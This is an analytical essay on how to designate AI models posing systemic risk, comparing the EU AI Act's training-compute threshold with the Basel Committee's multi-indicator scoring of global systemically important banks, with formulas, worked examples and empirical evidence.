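# Training compute or several indicators: how to designate AI models that pose systemic risk

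## What designation is for and what a proxy measures

Designation is an official classification that places a bank or an AI model under extra legal obligations. Bank supervisors adopted it after the financial crisis of 2007–08. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, the international body that writes common standards for national supervisors, scores the world's largest banks every year. The highest scorers become global systemically important banks (G-SIBs) and must hold more capital than other banks. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, similarly designates general-purpose AI models that pose "systemic risk". Their providers must test them for dangers, reduce those dangers, report serious incidents and guard the models against theft. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers that breach these duties.

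The Basel regime selects banks using a score that combines thirteen measurements of each bank, while the AI Act starts from one number for each model, the amount of computation used to train it.

### Harm to outsiders

The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks*, the chapter of its standards that sets out the scoring method, gives two reasons for placing extra duties on these banks. The first is that a bank that maximises its own profit may rationally take more risk than is good for the financial system, because the losses it would cause others, which economists call negative externalities, do not appear in its accounts. The second is moral hazard. If creditors expect the government to rescue a bank, they watch it less closely, the bank takes more risk, and distress becomes more likely.

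The externality argument also applies to AI. Recital 110 of the AI Act, part of the law's introductory explanation of its purpose, lists risks that include major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, easier routes to chemical or biological weapons, offensive hacking and disinformation. If a model helps someone write an attack that disables a hospital's computers, the patients have no contract with the model's provider and had no say in how carefully the provider tested it. Moral hazard has no obvious counterpart in AI, since nobody expects a state to bail out a failed model, so the case for designating AI models rests almost entirely on the externality.

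Extra duties cost money, so regulators do not impose them on everyone. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote for the state's governor, argues that obligations should match the risk and that a threshold exempts those for whom the burden would be pointless. It also acknowledges that a threshold splits a continuous range of risk in two. Some cases will therefore fall on the wrong side wherever the threshold is set.

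### General-purpose models, training compute and the FLOP

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into many products. The large language models behind chatbots are the standard example. One such model can draft letters, write software and answer medical questions, and a flaw in it can turn up in every product that contains it. The definition includes no numerical threshold, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rough criterion of more than 10²³ FLOP of training compute plus the ability to generate language, or images or video from text.

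Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A model consists largely of numerical values called parameters, often many billions of them, which training adjusts repeatedly as the model processes data. The Commission points out that training compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data, so this single figure reflects both the size of the model and the quantity of data.

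Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is one calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. In an example from *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week. About 53,000 such chips running at that speed would need a week to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. Real training runs need more chips, because chips never work at full speed throughout.

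### Indicators, proxies and two kinds of mistake

An indicator is a measurable quantity that a regulator uses as evidence of how much harm something could do, such as the value of the payments a bank processes in a year. Some indicators are proxies, meaning they stand in for a quantity nobody can measure directly. Supervisors cannot find out what a giant bank's collapse would cost without letting it collapse, so they measure its size and its debts to other banks. Training compute is likewise a proxy for what a model can do, and through that for the damage it could do.

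Harm potential is how much harm a model's misuse or malfunction, or a bank's failure, could cause, regardless of how likely it is. A bank that handles a large share of a country's payments has high harm potential even if careful management makes it unlikely to fail.

Proxies produce two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless bank or model that the rule designates. A rule that designated every model above 10²³ FLOP that can generate text would include one of the Commission's own examples, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that can only transcribe speech. A false negative is a dangerous bank or model that the rule misses. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) offers a possible example in ESM3, a model of protein biology trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the compute that triggers the presumption. Whether ESM3 is that dangerous is open to dispute, and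 the compute figure can't settle it. A false positive wastes a company's money on tests and paperwork, while a false negative leaves the public without protection it was supposed to have.

### How large, and how likely

The Basel Committee deliberately measures the impact of a bank's failure and not its likelihood. Supervisors who use their own judgement to correct a score must also ignore how risky the bank is. This can look perverse, since a reckless medium-sized bank might seem a more urgent worry than a prudent, much larger one.

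The Federal Reserve's *Calibrating the GSIB Surcharge*, in which the US central bank explains how it sets extra capital, shows why the separation makes sense. The expected loss (EL) from a bank is the loss to the financial system if it defaults (loss given default, or LGD) multiplied by the probability that it defaults (PD):

EL = LGD × PD

The Federal Reserve wants the expected loss from a G-SIB to be no larger than the expected loss from a big bank just outside the group. If a G-SIB's failure would do twice the damage, its probability of failure must be half as high. Capital is the lever, because a bank with more of it can absorb larger losses before it fails. From the record of the 50 largest US bank holding companies between 1987 and 2014, the Federal Reserve estimated how quickly capital lowers that probability, and derived the extra capital k, as a percentage of risk-weighted assets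 (assets counted according to how risky they are):

k = 2.18 × ln(LGD of the G-SIB ÷ LGD of the comparison bank)

A bank that would do twice the damage needs about 1.5 percentage points of extra capital, and one that would do four times the damage needs about 3. The calculation assumes that a bank with double the score would do double the damage. The Federal Reserve suspects that damage grows faster than the score, partly because a forced sale of a larger portfolio pushes prices down further.

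The score measures how much harm a bank's failure could cause, and the resulting duty to hold more capital makes failure less likely. If the score also included the probability of failure, a designated bank that raised capital would lower its score and lose the requirement that had made it safer.

Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, which suggests that designation targets both. The way classification works suggests that it targets harm potential. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model is classified either because its capabilities match those of the most advanced models or because the Commission finds its capabilities or impact equivalent. Evaluation, mitigation and security are duties that follow classification. This is the Basel pattern, and the argument about a system undoing itself applies here too, since a provider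 with excellent safeguards should not thereby escape the obligation to keep them.

Regulators also have a practical reason to use a proxy. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) accept that limits on risk itself would be better in principle. US aviation, for example, limits failures that would prevent a safe landing to no more than one per billion flight-hours. But they judged estimates of AI risk still highly unreliable, and recommended that companies rely mainly on capability when deciding whether a model needs more safeguards. A regulator who must classify models before much has gone wrong can't estimate risk any more reliably.

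Severity and likelihood are harder to separate for models than for banks, though. A bank's failure is one event, whereas thousands of people can misuse the same model, and a more capable model may increase both the damage one attacker can do and the number of people able to attempt an attack. Recital 110 also lists the ease of removing a model's guardrails as an influence on systemic risk, and that surely affects likelihood at least as much as severity. Harm potential is still the better target for designation, but an indicator of it will often partly reflect likelihood too.

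### Systemic risk in the AI Act

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk in one long sentence, which comes apart into three conditions:

1. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. Article 3(64) explains high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.
2. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
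3. It must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, that is, from the model into the products that other companies build on it.

The definition requires capability, while reach (how many people or businesses use a model) is one of two ways to satisfy the market condition. Under Recital 111, however, a model should count as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities *or* a significant impact on the market due to its reach. A less capable model with a hundred million users would therefore count under the recital, but might well not under a strict reading of the definition.

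*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), a legal analysis, shows the difficulty with hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce with apparent confidence. It cites error rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4. If hallucinations become less frequent as models improve, they are hard to call specific to the most advanced models, even when they reach millions of people. The analysis finds only a narrow argument for treating them as a systemic risk under the Act, which is that better models may make their errors more convincing. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online services, avoids this problem. Its duties on systemic risk apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, whether or not they are technically advanced.

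The market condition is also ambiguous. Under a narrow reading, in the spirit of the financial rules that the idea of systemic risk came from, damage to an election would count only to the extent that it affected commerce. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* argues for a wider reading, in which fundamental rights are part of the legal order that makes up the EU market. A designation rule would then have to find models that could do several quite different kinds of harm, so a single proxy would have more to cover.

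### Four tests for an indicator

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends that a threshold fit the purpose of the rule, and considers when a quantity becomes known, how hard it is to measure and whether outsiders can verify it. Heim and Koessler judge training compute by similar criteria. The first three tests below draw on both sources. I add a fourth, which matters only when a regulator uses more than one indicator.

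1. *Does it track harm?* An indicator should rise when harm potential rises and fall when it falls. Recital 111 sets a high bar and asks for "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and the systemic risk that goes with them. General measures can miss specialised dangers: *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that a system with certain kinds of training data may be dangerous in one field and still score poorly on broad tests of ability.

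2. *Is it known early enough?* A developer can estimate training compute before training starts. Test results need a finished model, and user numbers need a released one. A rule about the handling of training data is of little use if the developer learns that it applies only after release. Early knowledge can go stale, however. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing compute thresholds and finds that none attaches any obligation to inference, the running of a model after its training.

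3. *Can an outsider check it?* Heim and Koessler count this among the strengths of training compute, since the companies that rent out the chips could confirm how much a developer used. That possibility remains largely unused. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the regimes it compares all depend on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical means of verifying them. Outsiders who have access to a model can at least repeat a published test.

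4. *Does it add information to the others?* Two indicators that always move together amount to one indicator with double weight. Because training compute is roughly parameters multiplied by data, a regulator who already has the compute figure learns little about the scale of a model from adding the other two. The number of users is a different sort of fact, and could change the picture entirely.

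Few indicators pass all four tests. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes the usual trade-off: developers can measure training compute reliably, but it may be a poor proxy for risk, while data on actual use may reflect risk well but be difficult to obtain.

### One good proxy or several weaker ones

Designation can rely on one good proxy or combine several weaker ones. The Basel Committee chose several, arguing that they cover many dimensions of a bank's importance and are more robust than a small set. For AI, Heim and Koessler defend training compute as the best first filter available and suggest pairing it with capability tests or user numbers where it falls short. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* advises against using compute alone.

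Whether the average of several weak proxies can match one good proxy depends on how correlated the weak proxies' errors are. Suppose every proxy equals the true harm potential plus a random error, with a variance of 1 for the good proxy and 4 for each weak one. If the weak proxies' errors are independent, the average of *n* of them has an error variance of 4/*n*, so four weak proxies equal the good one and five beat it. If their errors correlate at 0.5, the variance of the average is 2 + 2/*n*, which never falls below 2, so no number of weak proxies can match the good one. A long list of indicators that all grow with the size of the training run probably resembles the second case.

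The arithmetic assumes that all the proxies measure the same quantity, but in the AI Act some indicate capability and others indicate reach. A regulator with a perfect measure of a model's capability would still not know its reach. A weak indicator of reach may therefore be worth more than another good indicator of capability, provided that the rule combines the two in a way that allows the weak one to affect the designation.

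## How the Basel score for global banks is calculated

The Basel score is an average, with set weights, of a bank's shares of thirteen indicators, such as the payments it made in a year. Supervisors calculate each share by dividing the bank's figure by the total for all the large banks in a worldwide sample. Chapter SCO40 of the Basel Framework, the Basel Committee's collection of standards, describes the method. Each November the Financial Stability Board (FSB), through which the major economies coordinate financial regulation, publishes the resulting list of global systemically important banks (G-SIBs). It named the first group in 2011, according to the FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025).

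### Five categories, thirteen indicators

The Basel Committee gives a reason for each of the five categories of indicators. Size counts because other banks cannot quickly take over a very large bank's business, and because its collapse would damage confidence elsewhere more than a smaller bank's would. Cross-jurisdictional activity reflects how hard it is to wind up a bank when authorities in several countries must act together. Interconnectedness covers the contracts through which one bank's losses can spread to others. A high substitutability score means, despite the category's name, that customers would struggle to replace the bank's services. Complexity reflects the time and money needed to wind up the bank.

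| Category (20% each) | Indicator | Weight | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | 20% | Assets plus commitments such as undrawn credit lines, with no adjustment for risk |
| Cross-jurisdictional activity | Cross-jurisdictional claims | 10% | What borrowers abroad owe the bank |
| | Cross-jurisdictional liabilities | 10% | What the bank owes abroad |
| Interconnectedness | Intra-financial system assets | 6.67% | Loans to, and other claims on, financial firms |
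| | Intra-financial system liabilities | 6.67% | Debts to financial firms |
| | Securities outstanding | 6.67% | Bonds, shares and other securities the bank has issued |
| Substitutability | Assets under custody | 6.67% | Securities the bank keeps safe for clients |
| | Payments activity | 6.67% | Payments the bank sends in a year |
| | Underwritten transactions | 3.33% | New shares and bonds the bank helps issuers to sell |
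| | Trading volume | 3.33% | Securities the bank buys and sells in a year |
| Complexity | Over-the-counter (OTC) derivatives | 6.67% | Face value of derivative contracts agreed outside an exchange |
| | Level 3 assets | 6.67% | Assets without an observable market price, which the bank values by estimate |
| | Trading and available-for-sale securities | 6.67% | Securities the bank trades or may sell |

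The indicators in a category share its 20% equally, except for the two at 3.33%. An indicator's weight therefore depends on how many others are in its category. Total exposures is alone in its category, so it has three times the weight of payments and six times that of trading volume.

### The formula and a worked example

Write *x* for the bank's amount on an indicator, *T* for the total across the sample and *w* for the weight. Before one correction, which concerns substitutability, the score is

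score = 10,000 × Σ *w* × (*x* ÷ *T*)

The sum covers all thirteen indicators. Multiplying it by 10,000 converts it to basis points, or hundredths of one per cent. A bank with 3% of the sample's total exposures scores 300 on size, and if it also has 3% of the total on every other indicator, its overall score is 300.

The example below uses an invented bank from a 2019 version of SCO40, where the Basel Committee included it to illustrate the arithmetic. The sample totals are the real end-2024 figures from the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*, which supervisors used in the November 2025 exercise. The Committee's example predates the trading-volume indicator, so the table gives the bank an assumed 1% of the sample's trading in bonds and 1% of the sample's trading in shares and other securities.

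| Indicator | Bank (€ billion) | Sample total (€ billion) | Indicator score | Points added to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total exposures | 2,000 | 112,282 | 178.1 | 35.6 |
| Cross-jurisdictional claims | 150 | 26,525 | 56.6 | 5.7 |
| Cross-jurisdictional liabilities | 100 | 21,778 | 45.9 | 4.6 |
| Intra-financial system assets | 300 | 11,305 | 265.4 | 17.7 |
| Intra-financial system liabilities | 100 | 11,117 | 90.0 | 6.0 |
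| Securities outstanding | 200 | 20,204 | 99.0 | 6.6 |
| Assets under custody | 20,000 | 227,864 | 877.7 | 58.5 |
| Payments activity | 100,000 | 3,448,906 | 289.9 | 19.3 |
| Underwritten transactions | 5 | 9,105 | 5.5 | 0.2 |
| Trading volume | 1% of each total | 242,670 and 250,876 | 100.0 | 3.3 |
| OTC derivatives | 30,000 | 715,872 | 419.1 | 27.9 |
| Level 3 assets | 40 | 756 | 529.1 | 35.3 |
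| Trading and available-for-sale securities | 200 | 4,445 | 449.9 | 30.0 |

The points add up to 250.7, which rounds to 251. Total exposures account for only 36 of them, while custody and the three complexity indicators account for 152. A second bank with the same €2 trillion of exposures but only 0.5% of the sample's total in each of the other four categories would score 76, far too low for designation, even though a rule based on size alone would treat the two banks the same.

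Because every figure is a share of the sample total, a bank's score can change even when its own figures do not. Between end-2013 and end-2024, the sample's total exposures grew from €66 trillion to €112 trillion. The size score of a bank with constant exposures of €2 trillion would have fallen from 302 to 178. Mok (2026), in *China overtakes US in aggregate bank systemic scores*, reports that the combined score of Chinese banks has passed that of American banks for the first time, as American banks' scores for size and substitutability fell. Those scores could have fallen without American banks shrinking, either because banks elsewhere grew faster or because the dollar weakened, since supervisors convert all amounts into euros.

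The effect of an extra euro on a bank's score depends on the indicator. An extra €1 billion of Level 3 assets adds about 0.88 points through that indicator, because the whole sample holds only €756 billion of them. An extra €1 billion of total exposures adds about 0.018 points through the size indicator, roughly a fiftieth as much. A bank that wants a lower score therefore gains more per euro by cutting Level 3 assets than by cutting other exposures.

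### Equal weights and the cap on substitutability

The Committee gives no reason in SCO40 for weighting the five categories equally. One possible reason is a lack of evidence. To estimate the weights, supervisors would need measurements of the damage from many giant banks' collapses, and no such record exists. Equal weights at least spare the Committee from having to argue that interconnectedness matters, say, one and a half times as much as complexity. But they are still a judgement, and the Committee soon had to correct the results.

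Equal weights did not give the categories equal influence. Across the sample, the shares in each category add up to 100%, so every category contributes the same total number of points. Those points hardly affect the ranking if most banks have similar shares, but they lift a few banks far above the rest if those banks dominate an activity, as happens in custody. A bank with a fifth of the sample's custody assets gets 133 points from that indicator alone, more than the 130 needed for designation.

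After applying the method to three years of data, the Basel Committee found in 2013 that substitutability affected the scores of banks dominant in payments, underwriting and custody more than it had intended. It capped the category score at 500 basis points. With the cap, the full calculation averages five category scores:

score = (size + cross-jurisdictional + interconnectedness + min(substitutability, 500) + complexity) ÷ 5

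In the Committee's original example, which has round invented sample totals, the bank holds a fifth of all custody assets and its substitutability score comes to 837. Uncapped, its total would be 350. The cap brings it down to 283, and that is enough to lower its capital requirement by a step. (Measured against the real totals for 2024, the same bank has a substitutability score of only 407, so the cap does not affect it.)

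Substitutability can now add at most 100 points, less than the 130 needed for designation, so the formula cannot designate a bank for its custody and payments business alone. Once a bank reaches that cap, further growth in those activities adds nothing to its score, even if the bank becomes harder to replace. The Committee evidently changed the formula because the category was affecting scores more than it thought it should. An index for AI models built from shares of a total would have the same problem with any concentrated indicator, and the number of users is probably one.

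### The sample, the cut-off and the buckets

The sample represents the world's banking sector. It consists of the 75 largest banks by total exposures, any other bank that was a G-SIB the year before (unless supervisors agree on a compelling reason to leave it out), and banks that national supervisors add. At the end of 2024, it included nearly 80 banks. Banks outside the sample with exposures above €200 billion must also publish their indicators, but their figures do not count toward the totals.

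A bank becomes a G-SIB when its score reaches 130 basis points. The Committee set this cut-off using end-2012 data and has kept it since. It is close to the average score, which is roughly 125 because the 10,000 basis points are spread across nearly 80 banks. The Committee sorts banks that reach the cut-off into buckets 100 points wide, each with a capital surcharge. The surcharge is a percentage of risk-weighted assets that the bank must hold, on top of the ordinary requirement, as common equity, the capital that absorbs losses first.

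The Chinese business news outlet 第一财经 (2026), in *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布*, gives the allocation that the FSB announced on 25 November 2026:

| Bucket | Score | Surcharge | Banks in the 2026 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | None |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | JPMorgan Chase |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC, ICBC |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | Agricultural Bank of China, Bank of China, Barclays, China Construction Bank, Crédit Agricole, Goldman Sachs, UBS |
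| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | Sixteen banks, among them Deutsche Bank, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo |

The same 29 banks were on the list in 2025, and only two changed buckets. BNP Paribas rose to bucket 3 and the Japanese group MUFG fell to bucket 1. The FSB attributed the moves mainly to changes in the size and structure of the banks' business, and the complexity indicators affected scores most.

JPMorgan is in bucket 4, so it scored at least 430 points, unless supervisors adjusted the result of the formula. Substitutability can contribute at most 100 points, so at least 330 must come from the other four categories. To get 330 points from those categories, a bank needs an average share of just over 4% of the sample's total in each, more than three times the share of an average bank in the sample.

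A bank with €1 trillion of risk-weighted assets that goes from 329 to 330 points moves up a bucket and must find another €5 billion of capital. But the buckets keep duties roughly in line with scores, whereas the AI Act imposes the same set of duties on every systemic-risk model. The fifth bucket is empty and serves as a deterrent. If a bank lands in it, the Committee will add more buckets above it.

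Supervisors may override the formula only in exceptional cases and on documented evidence. A home supervisor needs a stronger case to lower its own bank's requirement than to raise it.

### Why the Committee did not use a market model

The main alternative to indicators was a statistical model that estimates how much each bank contributes to the risk of the whole financial system. Such models often use share prices to measure how far a bank's losses coincide with losses in the rest of the system. In the 2019 version of SCO40, the Basel Committee said that these models were at a very early stage, that it doubted their results were robust, and that they might not capture all the ways in which a bank matters to the system. The version in force since 2021 still calls indicators more robust than the available models but no longer explains why.

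A measure based on share prices would also have mixed the damage from a bank's failure with the likelihood of that failure, which the Committee wanted to exclude, and with guesses about a rescue. A bank's shares fall when investors think it more likely to fail, and they may hold up better if investors expect the government to step in. An indicator such as assets under custody doesn't depend on either expectation.

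Anyone can also check a bank's score, because the Basel Committee (2025) published the sample totals, every sampled bank's indicators and the thresholds with its 2025 results. A bank can use these to work out in advance how an acquisition would change its surcharge. But the scores are less current than share prices, and those published in November 2025 described balance sheets from the end of 2024. An eleven-month delay probably does little harm for capital requirements that banks take years to meet. It would be a much more serious defect in a rule for AI models, which can go from the front of the field to the middle in that time.

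### The 2018 review and the current one

The Committee reviews the method every three years. The review completed in July 2018 added a thirteenth indicator, trading volume. Underwriting already covered the primary market, where companies sell new securities. Trading volume covers the secondary market, where investors trade existing securities and would have trouble doing so if a major dealer disappeared. The Committee treated the two indicators as complements and split underwriting's weight between them, so underwriting fell from 6.67% to 3.33%. The published sample totals include trading volume from the end of 2021 onwards.

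The review's other substantial change was that all countries now include a banking group's insurance subsidiaries in six indicators: total exposures, the three measures of interconnectedness, OTC derivatives and Level 3 assets. Previously, some countries included them and others did not, so two similar groups could get different scores.

The Basel Committee said it would look for another way to measure substitutability so that it could remove the cap on that category at the next review, but the cap still applied in the 2025 exercise. On 16 October 2026 the Committee opened a consultation on the whole method (Basel Committee, 2026). According to *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting* (Walker, 2026), 60% fewer banks would report without being scored if the threshold rose to €350 billion.

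On the same day the Committee published final amendments against window dressing, in which a bank shrinks its balance sheet just before the date supervisors measure it. FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank ‘window dressing’* reports the evidence behind the amendments: the Committee had found banks making sizeable adjustments around the end of the year, especially to their derivatives. Derivatives count towards complexity, so a bank near a boundary could move to a lower bucket by reducing them for a few weeks.

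### The second American method

American G-SIBs calculate two scores, and the Federal Reserve imposes whichever surcharge is higher. The first score uses Basel's method. The second replaces substitutability, the category that Basel had to cap, with short-term wholesale funding, which is money that a bank borrows for short periods from financial firms and other large investors. If these lenders all refuse to renew their loans at once, the bank must sell assets quickly, and the falling prices hurt everyone else who holds them. Such funding surely makes a failure more likely as well as more damaging, so the second method separates potential harm from likelihood less cleanly than Basel's does.

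It also handles the remaining nine indicators differently. Instead of dividing each amount by a sample total that changes every year, it multiplies the amount by a coefficient that the Federal Reserve fixed in 2015:

score = Σ *c* × *x* + *f* × (*F* ÷ RWA)

Here *x* is the bank's amount on an indicator, and *c* is the coefficient for that indicator. *F* is the bank's short-term wholesale funding, with more weight on the less stable kinds. RWA is the bank's risk-weighted assets, and *f* is another fixed coefficient.

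If every large bank in the world doubled all its balances, the Basel scores would not change, because each bank's share would stay the same. Under the American method, the first part of the score would double, while the funding part would not change because it is a ratio. Basel has the better measure if the damage from a bank's failure depends on its weight within the system. If the damage depends on the absolute size of the losses, the doubling would make the system more dangerous and the Basel score would not reflect it. However, the American method's fixed coefficients let inflation and ordinary economic growth raise scores year after year. The AI Act contains both types of measure. Its 10²⁵ FLOP threshold is fixed, while its definition of high-impact capabilities depends on the capabilities of the most advanced models.

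The choice of method makes a large difference for American banks. *JP Morgan attracts bigger add-on from Fed’s G-Sib scoring* (Migliorato, 2025) found that JPMorgan's domestic surcharge was double its Basel surcharge, which implies rates of 5% and 2.5%. *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record* (Walker, 2026) reports that, a year later, the gap between American and Basel surcharges was the widest on record and six American banks faced a higher surcharge at home than under Basel.

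The Federal Reserve has proposed a revision that could narrow the gap. Volkova (2026), in *Clash of titans*, reports that it would take risk-weighted assets out of the funding term. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley support this change, while JPMorgan and Bank of America have raised concerns. The formula may explain the split. If two banks each have $200 billion of short-term funding, but one has $1.6 trillion of risk-weighted assets and the other has $500 billion, their ratios today are 0.125 and 0.4. Without the denominator, their funding would count the same, so the larger bank would lose an advantage that comes entirely from its size.

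The revision was close to completion at the start of December 2026. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, testified that finishing the surcharge rules along with wider capital reforms would give banks more certainty in their planning, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*. The Federal Reserve is also considering whether to adjust the fixed dollar thresholds in its own regulations for inflation every five years.

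## Whether the bank scores track systemic risk

Nobody can check the Basel scores against the damage giant banks cause when they fail, because governments have rescued most of those that got into trouble. Researchers instead compare the scores with estimates of systemic risk based on share prices, or with the bailout money banks received in the 2007–09 crisis. Two cases from March 2023 add some direct evidence.

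### Three yardsticks from the stock market

Most of this research uses three measures. The Basel Committee's *Evaluation of the impact and efficacy of the Basel III reforms* (2022), which tested whether the Committee's post-crisis rules had worked, used all three.

Marginal expected shortfall (MES) is the average loss on a bank's shares on the days when the whole market falls most. If a bank's shares fell by an average of 6% on the market's worst 5% of trading days, its MES is 6%.

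ΔCoVaR (delta-CoVaR) builds on value-at-risk (VaR), the loss that a bank or a financial system exceeds only with some small probability, such as 5%:

ΔCoVaR = VaR of the system when the bank is in distress − VaR of the system when the bank is in its normal state

SRISK is a sum of money, the capital that a bank would have to raise in a severe crisis to keep operating normally:

SRISK = required capital ratio × (debt + equity after the crisis) − equity after the crisis

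Equity here means the market value of the bank's shares, and researchers usually set the required ratio at 8%. Suppose a bank has €900 billion of debt and shares worth €100 billion. If a crisis would halve its share price, it would have €50 billion of equity and need 8% of €950 billion, or €76 billion, so its SRISK is €26 billion. If its shares would fall by only 20%, it would have €80 billion of equity and need €78.4 billion, so its SRISK would be zero. Now suppose a bank a tenth as large has €95 billion of debt and €5 billion of equity, and a crisis would halve its share price. Its SRISK is €5.3 billion. It would rank above the larger bank whose shares fall by only 20%, although the larger bank's failure would surely do more damage.

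SRISK therefore mixes harm potential with the likelihood of trouble, which the Basel Committee wanted to keep apart. MES has a similar problem, since it measures how much a crisis hurts the bank and not how much the bank hurts everyone else. ΔCoVaR measures how badly the system does when the bank is in distress. For that reason Busch and colleagues (2021), in a paper for the European Central Bank, judged it the closest of the common market measures to what the Basel score is meant to capture. But ΔCoVaR only measures whether a bank and the system tend to do badly together. A recession that hits every bank at once can produce a high ΔCoVaR for a bank that did nothing to cause it.

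### Categories with a wide spread count for more

Researchers can measure how far the five categories depart from the equal influence that the Committee intended, and they need no outside benchmark to do so. In *Pitfalls in systemic-risk scoring* (2019), Benoit, Hurlin and Pérignon examined data on 119 banks and concluded that the method severely distorts how much capital each bank must hold. An earlier version, *Transparent Systemic-Risk Scoring* (2016), gives the statistics for 106 banks at the end of 2014.

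The average bank scores about 100 basis points in every category, but the spread differs between categories. A bank one standard deviation above the average in size gains 20 points in its total score (a fifth of 100), while one standard deviation in substitutability, before the cap, adds 37 points. So an equally weighted average in effect weights each category by its spread.

| Category | Standard deviation (basis points) | Correlation with size | Average correlation with the other four | Share of the variation in total scores |
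|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size (total exposures) | 100 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 17% |
| Interconnectedness | 96 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 17% |
| Substitutability, capped | 124 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 19% |
| Complexity | 152 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 26% |
| Cross-jurisdictional activity | 135 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 21% |

The last column is calculated from the standard deviations and correlations that Benoit and colleagues published. Complexity has a nominal weight of 20% but accounts for about 26% of the differences between banks' scores, roughly one and a half times as much as size does.

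The researchers propose dividing each category's scores by their standard deviation before averaging. With the same correlations, every category's share would be between 18% and 22%, and the cap on substitutability would be unnecessary. In the 2015 exercise, this method selected the same 30 banks as the official one but sorted them differently. Bank of America would have needed €5.2 billion more capital and the Chinese bank ICBC €8.4 billion more, while HSBC would have needed €5 billion less. Part of the difference comes from the new bucket boundaries, which the researchers had to choose themselves.

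Without the cap, JPMorgan Chase would have scored 629 instead of 495, and Citigroup 495 instead of 427. Each would have been a bucket higher, and together they would have needed €17 billion more capital. But no bank lost its designation because of the cap.

With data from a year earlier, standardising added China Construction Bank to the list and removed Standard Chartered and State Street. State Street owes its designation to its custody business. Whether dropping it is an improvement depends on how much harm the failure of a dominant custodian would do. If such a bank is hard to replace, the score should preserve the wide spread between banks in custody. Standardising provides no evidence that the categories deserve the equal influence it gives them.

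Exchange rates can also hide a real change in a bank's business. In a letter to the Basel Committee, Benoit, Hurlin and Pérignon (2017) reported that JPMorgan had substantially reduced its indicators in dollars between 2014 and 2015, but the dollar's rise against the euro cancelled the whole improvement. They suggested holding exchange rates constant from one year to the next. Deliberate manipulation could also distort the scores. The 2016 paper found no banks bunched just below the bucket boundaries, but the Committee has since found banks adjusting their balance sheets at the end of the year.

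### Size alone and the full score

The AI Act's compute threshold is based on scale, so the bank evidence is most useful for showing how much the other indicators add to size. Supervisors collect twelve indicators besides size from every bank, and that effort is hard to justify if the additional data barely change the ranking.

Differences in size account for most of the variation in banks' scores. In the Cleveland Fed's *Sizing Up Systemic Risk* (2017), Haubrich and DeKoning used reports filed by large American banks to fit a straight line relating scores to total exposures. The line explained 91% of the variation in scores, with each extra $1 trillion of exposures adding 147 points. They also used principal component analysis, a method for finding common factors behind a set of numbers. The first factor accounted for more than 80% of the variation in scores and had a correlation of 96%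 with exposures.

The 91% figure probably overstates how well size predicts the score. The line has no constant term, so a bank with no exposures scores zero, and statistical software usually reports a higher figure for such lines than for ordinary ones. Size is also part of the score, which raises the figure. The international data in the table above imply a correlation of 0.88 between size and the full score, so size explains about 77% of the variation. When size is removed from the score, its correlation with the average of the other four categories is 0.82, and it explains 67% of the variation. Size therefore leaves about a third unexplained. Little of that third comes from interconnectedness, which has a correlation of 0.92 with size and is close to a second measure of it. Substitutability, with a correlation of 0.56, adds the most new information.

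That information matters for a small number of banks. The Office of Financial Research's *Size Alone is Not Sufficient to Identify Systemically Important Banks* (2017), from a research body within the US Treasury, scored 34 American banks and US subsidiaries of foreign banks on data from the end of 2015. Six of the eight American G-SIBs were also the six largest banks. The other two were the custody banks, Bank of New York Mellon and State Street:

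| Bank | Size score | Custody score | Full score | G-SIB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Bancorp | 65 | 86 | 41 | No |
| PNC | 53 | 6 | 34 | No |
| Bank of New York Mellon | 51 | 1,686 | 160 | Yes |
| State Street | 32 | 1,521 | 148 | Yes |
| Northern Trust | 17 | 435 | 56 | No |

Designating the eight largest American banking groups by exposures instead of by the full score would have replaced the two custodians with U.S. Bancorp and PNC, whose full scores are far below 130. *Systemic Importance Indicators for 33 U.S. Bank Holding Companies* (Allahrakha, Glasserman and Young, 2015), an earlier study from the same office, had likewise concluded that supervisors need to watch several aspects of a bank's importance.

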